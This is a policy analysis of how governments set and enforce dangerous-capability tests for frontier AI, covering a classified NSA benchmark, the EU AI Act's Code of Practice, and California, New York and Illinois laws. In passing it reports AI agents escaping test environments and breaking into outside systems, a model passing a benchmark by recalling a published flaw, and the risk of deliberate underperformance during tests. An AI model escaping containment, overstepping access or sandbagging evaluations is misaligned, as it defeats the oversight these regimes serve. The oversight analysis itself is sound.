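A classified test is harder to train for than a public one, and a model is less likely to get through it by recalling a published flaw, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench. A classified test can also include material that would be dangerous to publish, such as unpatched flaws or methods learned from foreign intelligence services.

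The protection is strongest against companies that never see the results. A developer that receives an assessment of each model will gradually learn what the NSA looks for, especially if the agency reuses tasks. To prevent this, officials would have to keep writing new tasks, and the public could not tell whether they did.

Outsiders can't check a secret test for common faults, such as tasks that miss the hardest step of an attack or testers who give up too soon. Readers of AISI's published work can object that The Last Ones has no active defenders and discount the result, but nobody outside government and the participating companies can examine the NSA's benchmark in this way. Tech Policy Press also sees an accountability problem in having the same classified process set the threshold and inform the verdict on each model.

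Fair treatment is just as hard to verify. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits between the company and the government were unresolved in May, according to Tom's Hardware. The NSA may well judge Anthropic's models the same way as everyone else's, but it couldn't show this publicly without revealing the test, and Anthropic would have difficulty proving any unfair treatment.

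The secrecy also has commercial effects. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't know the criteria, which companies are covered or which trusted partners get models early. Nolan reports a concern that the US government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. A small developer that wasn't at the briefing has to decide whether to join the programme without having read its terms.

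Much of this secrecy is unnecessary for the test. The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require officials to hide the voluntary framework. They could publish the rules for taking part, the domains, the level of elicitation and the number of models designated while keeping every task secret. AISI's reports already include much of this kind of information. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 paper from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions. Publishing the framework would be an easy first step and wouldn't help companies pass the test.

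### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits. They will monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. The other two layers are independent outside review and board oversight.

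The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biology, chemistry and models that act outside their permitted limits. As a task list, it does little more than name domains, since a company can satisfy the description with whatever tests it already runs. Meta and Nvidia signed, although neither was among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft had an agreement but didn't sign.

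The accord also moves checking away from government, because the companies choose their own outside reviewers. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest developers are encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC in October that his new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had "set out a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, but he didn't describe the protocol (quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). In November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

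The accord could still gain some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. A developer sued over a disaster might then have to explain why it had no outside audit.

The task force also has 120 days to report to Trump on risks and on standards for advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter reportedly proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would restore part of the compulsory reporting that ended in January 2025, but it would cover incidents instead of test results.

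### Common practice between countries

Government institutes also compare methods through an international network, which the US launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In joint exercises, several institutes have tested the same models and examined how choices such as language and test set-up affected the results. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

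The network's agreement covers how to measure, which makes results easier to compare. But membership doesn't give an institute access to a developer's unreleased models, and each government still chooses its own domains. AISI and CAISI went beyond a shared method in their work on Kimi K3 and jointly issued a single set of findings.

Political statements remain more general. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dated 10 November, begins from the principle that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Washington's unpublished framework could make such cooperation harder. Conner asks, among other things, whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, and with it much of the public evidence about what they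 can do before release.

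## The European Union's list and the power behind it

The British and American institutes need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, test them and fine providers that break the rules. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out which risks the evaluations should cover and how rigorous they should be. The Commission, through its AI Office, judges whether a provider has met its duty under the Act.

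### What the Act requires

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It must also be one that could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order.

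Providers of these models must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

Article 55 requires a company to evaluate its model but doesn't name a risk domain, a capability threshold or a test. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, gives examples that include biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The article's phrase "standardised protocols" also implies more agreement than evaluators have reached so far.

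### How the Code came to list four risks

The Commission published the Code in July 2025, but independent experts led the drafting. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out what providers of the most advanced models should do. The chapter carries the names of nine chairs and vice-chairs from three working groups. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe nine months of work and several rounds of drafting, with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

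The list of risks shrank during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, had six: the four in the final version, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, automated research had become part of loss of control, and discrimination had moved to a secondary list that signatories only had to consider. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament objected that this made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. Industry groups objected that compulsory outside evaluation went further than the Act. The final Code keeps outside evaluation, with exceptions.

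The Act's definition of systemic risk gives some support for moving discrimination, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models also discriminate. But it also mentions fundamental rights, so the critics had a legal basis too.

The Code's list draws on earlier research. Its appendix names 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, including eight of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. The other, political strategy, doesn't appear by name. Two of the Code's drafters, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, co-authored Shevlane's paper.

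### Four required risks and a search for others

Signatories must assess four "specified" systemic risks for every model the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
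- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Manipulation is where the Code adds most to what companies had chosen for themselves, since few of their own policies include it.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues list many examples to draw on, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to animals. A provider must consider these but may conclude that its model doesn't pose them as systemic risks. It must analyse the four specified risks in full before it can conclude the same about them.

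The Code becomes less specific at each of the four levels of a task list.

| Level | What the Code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Four domains for every model, and five broad areas to search for others | Which further risks the model poses |
| Capability threshold | Measurable levels for each of the four domains, including at least one that the model has not reached | Where the levels lie and how much risk is acceptable |
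| Test task | State-of-the-art methods, including some open-ended testing | The individual tasks |
| Pass mark | A safety margin appropriate to the risk | The score that counts as a warning and the size of the margin |

A developer can fall short of even these general rules. The Code requires signatories to set levels for all four specified risks, but OpenAI, which has signed it, sets none for manipulation in its public framework. GPT-6 Astra has also reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level for cyber offence, so OpenAI needs to define a higher one. OpenAI may already have added the manipulation levels and the higher cyber level to the unredacted framework that signatories give the AI Office, which isn't public.

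A provider may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment. This rule is stronger than most company policies because it connects the test results to the release decision. However, the provider defines "acceptable" and applies that definition itself, much as it would under its own framework.

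### The standards for a good test

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for evaluations without naming any particular test. An evaluation must be accurate in its own setting, give a fair indication of how the model would behave outside it, and have results that others can reproduce.

The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Testers have to match the skill and effort of the attackers in their threat model, and give the AI model the tools it is likely to have when deployed. They also have to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. A provider worried about a well-funded criminal group couldn't rely on a few simple prompts. OpenAI's 29-hour attempt to break a browser with Astra is closer to what the appendix seems to require.

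Testing teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. The White House framework guarantees no minimum testing time.

The standard rises over time because the Code defines "state of the art" as research and technology that go beyond accepted best practice. A provider that kept using a saturated biology benchmark would find it increasingly hard to argue that it met the definition. This avoids the problem Anthropic had with fixed evaluations, but it makes compliance harder to judge, since competent experts may disagree about whether a method is at the forefront.

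Under one large exemption, a provider can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, raise no materially different scenarios for harm, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, and a new flagship model would rarely qualify.

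Before release, signatories prepare a Model Report for the AI Office describing their tests, scoring, elicitation and results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. The samples could reveal that a model failed for a trivial reason, such as a broken tool, which would not be visible in a summary score. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the regulator may know far more than the public.

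### The rule on outside evaluators

Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. The first exception is for models that are similarly safe or safer. The second is for providers that search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

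The second exception could matter a lot because few organisations can test for specialised biological or cyber risks. A provider that says no evaluator was available has to justify the exception to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't require it to delay the release until one is free.

An evaluator must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or managerially. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably fail this test. It is less clear whether a firm that does occasional paid work for several developers would also fail.

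Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the difference the rule could make. Outside reviewers found that Anthropic, which has signed the Code, had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. If the chapter applied in full to the model, Anthropic must have either arranged an undisclosed assessment or relied on an exception.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Access to those versions would help groups such as SecureBio when models refuse to attempt their tests. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

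The Commission treats outside testing as a legal duty as well as a promise in the Code. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the AI Act itself obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). However, Article 55 doesn't mention external experts, and the related recital allows internal or independent testing. The Commission could still argue that a state-of-the-art evaluation now needs outsiders, but a court could reject that interpretation. The question matters most for companies that declined to sign the Code or signed only part of it.

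### What a provider gains by signing

Some accounts describe the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity". This is wrong, because the Act reserves that benefit for providers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Articles 53 and 55 treat the two differently:

- A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers.
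- A provider that follows a code of practice drawn up under Article 56 may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.
- A provider that does neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

A presumption of compliance would require the Commission to assume that a provider complied until it found evidence otherwise. A signatory instead has a recognised way to argue that it complies, which the Commission can examine and reject. Samwald and colleagues say in the chapter's objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

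Signing still has practical value. A signatory knows in advance what kind of evidence the AI Office expects, whereas a company that uses another method has to persuade officials that it is adequate. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Code is likely to influence even companies that don't sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

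A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the law. To fine a signatory that skipped an outside evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its duties under the Act. The Code is the most detailed account of what Article 55 requires, but it is binding only indirectly, because the legal duty is the short, general one in the Act.

### The Commission's powers

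The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets it conduct its own evaluation of the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The Commission must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before conducting an evaluation.

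The scientific panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. The panel can influence the list through its alerts, which can lead to an evaluation, and through relevant information that signatories must take into account when they search for risks beyond the required four.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that runs it. This can include every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the tests secret.

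The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This may be awkward because the most skilled evaluators often work for developers. SecureBio, for example, tests OpenAI's models and is helping to build the Commission's assessment framework. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such a group, but a provider could object to its appointment.

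Article 92 doesn't limit the Commission to tests a provider has already run, so the Commission could write its own tasks and require access to run them, a power neither AISI nor CAISI has. Those tasks would come closer than anything in the Code to a government task list with legal force.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must first have at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the market. In an urgent case, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

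The Commission has less control before a release than these powers suggest. Signatories must deliver the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market, and the AI Office can let them send the full version up to 15 business days later. The release doesn't require approval, so officials may still be reading about a model's cyber capabilities while customers are using it. They could intervene earlier, but only if they learned of the danger from another source.

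The AI Office also needs people who can check what companies tell it. When the Code came out, its chairs called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit. They contrasted the Commission's hiring with AISI's. AISI has no regulations to enforce, but it had recruited experts from the leading developers by actively searching for them and paying much more. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories want the EU to independently verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

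### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI companies. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

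A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies had received requests, but most of the requests were about copyright and training data. Virkkunen later put the number of companies asked about safety at around ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. That fits the assumption of the Code's chairs that the systemic risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

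Officials asked the companies what safety measures they had, how they used external experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. They also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. The Commission is therefore beginning to supply details that the Code left out. However, guidance in a letter is easier to revise than the Code and harder for outsiders to examine.

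It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding and says a provider could be fined for ignoring one. But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and in parts of EU law a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes that distinction for certain AI systems, not for general-purpose models. Since Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, the companies probably risked a fine if they stayed silent. According to Virkkunen, all of them replied, so nobody has had to settle the question.

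### The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed. Uuk adds that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

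Both companies had filed incident reports, which the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports didn't give a complete picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Under the Code, a signatory should send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Because the five days start only when the company learns of the breach, the deadline is of little use if, as Virkkunen suspects, companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

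Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would have to deal with an exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute whether the law covers the summer's incidents. The companies could argue that the agents were in internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

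The European Commission's guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), offers a second argument. Under the guidance, a company can put a model on the market by building it into its own system, and the exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. This argument would help against a company that uses a powerful unreleased model in its daily work, but it is weaker against one that was only testing the model. The outcome may depend on facts about each incident that the companies haven't published.

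The dispute affects dangerous-capability testing because a cyber evaluation can itself cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If the Act applies only after a model reaches the market, the Commission could penalise a company for evaluating a released model badly but might have no power over a dangerous evaluation of an unreleased one.

### Evaluators inside the company

The Commission is also considering a more intrusive form of outside testing. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November, the Commission's AI Office announced an online workshop on "embedded evaluations" for January 2027. In these evaluations, independent evaluators work with a provider over an extended period and have much the same access as an employee to its models, systems, staff and documents. They could examine models that the provider uses only internally, or check whether the tests described in a Model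 Report match what its staff did.

The AI Office has asked for proposals on who should qualify as an evaluator, what access evaluators need, and when a company may redact or delay their findings. It has also raised the possibility of a regulator grading evaluators. The workshop can't create new duties, but the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and its drafters wanted signatories to interpret it in line with the AI Office's guidance. If the office concluded that embedded evaluation had become the state of the art for some risks, it could press signatories to accept such evaluations without revising the Code.

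## Laws that hold a developer to its own list

The EU requires state-of-the-art tests for four named risks, but California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own tests and then hold it to that choice. Each state's law defines the kinds of catastrophe that count, and the developer writes a framework explaining how it checks for them. The laws don't require the framework to be ambitious, but the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't publish it or doesn't follow it.

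### What California's SB 53 requires

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

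Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue below that threshold that trains an enormous model must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to explain how it tests for danger.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

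- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyber category may not cover a criminal group that closely directs a model during an attack, because people are supervising the model, even though Murray and colleagues gave their experts a scenario with that kind of attacker. The act's list omits manipulation. The act also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so its baseline resembles the one Google DeepMind uses, a world without generative AI.

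A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. Five are the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its review before release, and the risks of using models internally. The others are technical standards, the security of unreleased models, incidents, internal governance and revisions to the framework. The act doesn't set a threshold, test or pass mark for any of them. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessors, but the act doesn't require it to hire any.

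A large developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part, in a system card or elsewhere, by the time it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

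The act therefore requires every large developer to report, but it requires a particular test, or a particular response to the result, only if the developer's framework includes it.

### Penalties and changes of mind

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue.

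Only the Attorney General can bring a case. Staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the act protects them from retaliation. Such reports could matter a lot because outsiders can rarely see whether a company ran a test the way it promised.

Of the three laws, only California's was in force in early December 2026, so neither New York nor Illinois could yet have penalised a developer. California's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from January 2027, but they will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. They could show that employees had complained, but not which company had broken its framework.

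A developer may weaken its framework at any time. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The act doesn't define "material" or let any official reject a justification as unconvincing. Even a change as large as OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework would be lawful if the company explained it on time.

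From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine which companies the act covers. The act requires no similar review of its three kinds of catastrophe, so legislators would have to notice for themselves if that list became outdated.

### What New York and Illinois change

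New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Both states largely copied California's definitions and structure. The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
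| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

The wording of the two states' laws also differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A promise to run "appropriate evaluations" might satisfy California's requirement but not New York's, though a court may have to decide how much detail is enough.

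A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It can make rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring further reports or requiring companies to send it their frameworks. The office could therefore explain what "in detail" means without waiting for a lawsuit. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. The amendment made New York's penalties much lower than the original $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

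Illinois's main addition is the audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first American law to require large AI developers to have third-party audits. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

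### What an auditor can check

In Illinois, an auditor must assess whether the company is complying with its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The company must publish a summary of the audit. This account is based on MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it.

An auditor can establish more when a company's framework is precise. Suppose a company promises to test every new model on virology with the safeguards off, and to have a named committee review any score above 31% before release. An auditor can ask for the test records, check which version of the model was tested, and find out when the committee met. If the company promises only to assess biological risk by appropriate methods, the auditor can confirm little more than that it ran some tests and considered them appropriate.

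Neither audit would show that the virology test could detect a model capable of helping a novice make a weapon. To show that, an auditor would have to judge the company's own threat model and choice of proxy task. An auditor might treat a missing test as a "material gap", but the phrase could refer only to a gap between the framework and what the company did. After Anthropic and others raised concerns, lawmakers amended the bill to clarify what the audit should include, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

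California has begun regulating auditors before requiring any audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But SB 813 explicitly doesn't require developers to have an audit.

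Under AB 1405, California will set up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of a company's compliance with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must have no interests that would impair their independence, and they can't review their own earlier work. They must report the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

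SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to show the state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state still doesn't write a task list, but it will see the applicants' lists and judge whether the applicants are competent. If several approved organisations used the same biology tests, a developer would find it harder to argue that a much weaker set was reasonable.

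A developer also has some reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm that a model caused, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could encourage serious audits, but a company may also look for the cheapest audit that would persuade a court.

SB 813 allows the audited company to pay its auditor at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. Even without a fee, an investigation can depend heavily on the company's help. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but few non-profits could easily have paid for those credits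 themselves.

On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 instead of January 2028. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that he also asked for recommendations, by 16 November, on placing these organisations inside frontier companies and having them verify frameworks and risk assessments. Placing them there would bring California closer to the embedded evaluations the European Commission is considering.

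### A biology test that disappears

The three laws would apply differently to the following case. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to run a virology test on every new frontier model. On 1 March 2028 it deletes the promise, and on 1 April it releases a model without running the test.

If the change was material, California law would require the developer to publish the revised framework and its reasons by 31 March. If the developer had waited until 3 March to make the change, it could lawfully have published its explanation on 2 April, the day after the release. Its report on the model has to cover only assessments made under the framework, so it could leave out the virology test.

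The Attorney General could act if the developer missed the deadline or gave a false reason, for example by calling the test outdated when the real reason was an alarming early score. If the developer had already run the test under the old framework, it would arguably have to report that result too. But if it honestly said it preferred a cheaper test, it would have done nothing unlawful.

New York's law would probably lead to the same result. The developer's only additional risk is an argument that, without the test, its framework no longer describes "in detail" how it assesses biological capabilities. That argument would be weak if the framework still contained two other biology tests.

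In Illinois, an auditor would compare the developer's conduct with its framework and find that they matched on the day of release. The auditor could still object if the framework required the board to approve changes and the board had never seen this change. Because audits are annual, even that objection might come months after customers started using the model.

If the developer instead skips the test first and deletes the promise afterwards, it has broken its own framework in all three states. In California and New York, the Attorney General would probably need a tip from an employee to find out. In Illinois, an auditor who checked the dates should notice, so audits are much better at catching this than a promise withdrawn before the test was skipped.

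A law that stopped companies from withdrawing tests could force them to keep running tests they no longer trust. If Anthropic had promised to run SecureBio's screening task, for example, it couldn't drop the test now that it doubts the results. A better rule might require the developer to publish its reasons for dropping a test before the release and name the replacement, but none of the three laws does this.

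### Trust, verification and the incentive to promise little

The first argument for letting companies write the list is that no one knows much about which tests are right. California's approach follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the governor. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) develop the argument in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

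They warn that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but that if it waits for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and they have to disclose evidence about the risks. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

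The history of biology benchmarks supports part of this argument. If California had written LAB-Bench into law in 2024, developers would be legally required to run a test that strong models pass easily. But the argument is stronger for flexible tests than for letting developers choose their own thresholds, because a state could fix the level of danger that matters and let the tests change. The argument also depends on developers actually being checked, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They treat the amount of detail in a framework as a choice the state has yet to make.

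The report also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. All three did the work before they moved, and the moves may only reflect how few people specialise in the subject, but they are still a reason to want other assessments of the approach.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California act relies on trusting developers because it provides no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group says enforcement will therefore depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 813 addresses this only in part, because developers can choose not to hire one of the new auditors.

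Better checking would also strengthen the incentive these laws already give developers to make vague promises. A company can break only the promises it has made, so specific promises carry more legal risk. Suppose one developer promises 20 tests, each with a deadline and a pass mark, and has a 5% chance of slipping on each one in a given year. If the slips are independent, it has a 64% chance of breaking its framework at least once that year. A competitor that promises "appropriate evaluations" has almost no chance of a clear breach, even if it tests much less. An annual audit would make the first company more likely to be caught but would hardly affect the second.

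The fines alone are too small to explain much. The first developer would average one breach a year, for which California could fine it at most $1 million. An official finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably do more damage, especially if it was selling shares to the public. Companies can also become less willing to make precise promises even when there is no threat of a fine. Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule after missing a deadline, well before SB 53 existed.

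Developers also have some reasons to write detailed frameworks. Detail may reassure customers, and a very vague framework might not count as compliant, particularly in New York. But a company can meet both concerns by describing its procedures at length while committing to very little. The state could address this more directly with a minimum standard that requires every framework to name at least one test for each kind of catastrophe, the result that would cause concern, and what the company would then do. Developers would still choose the tests, but an auditor in Illinois would have specific commitments to check.

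### Australia's proposal

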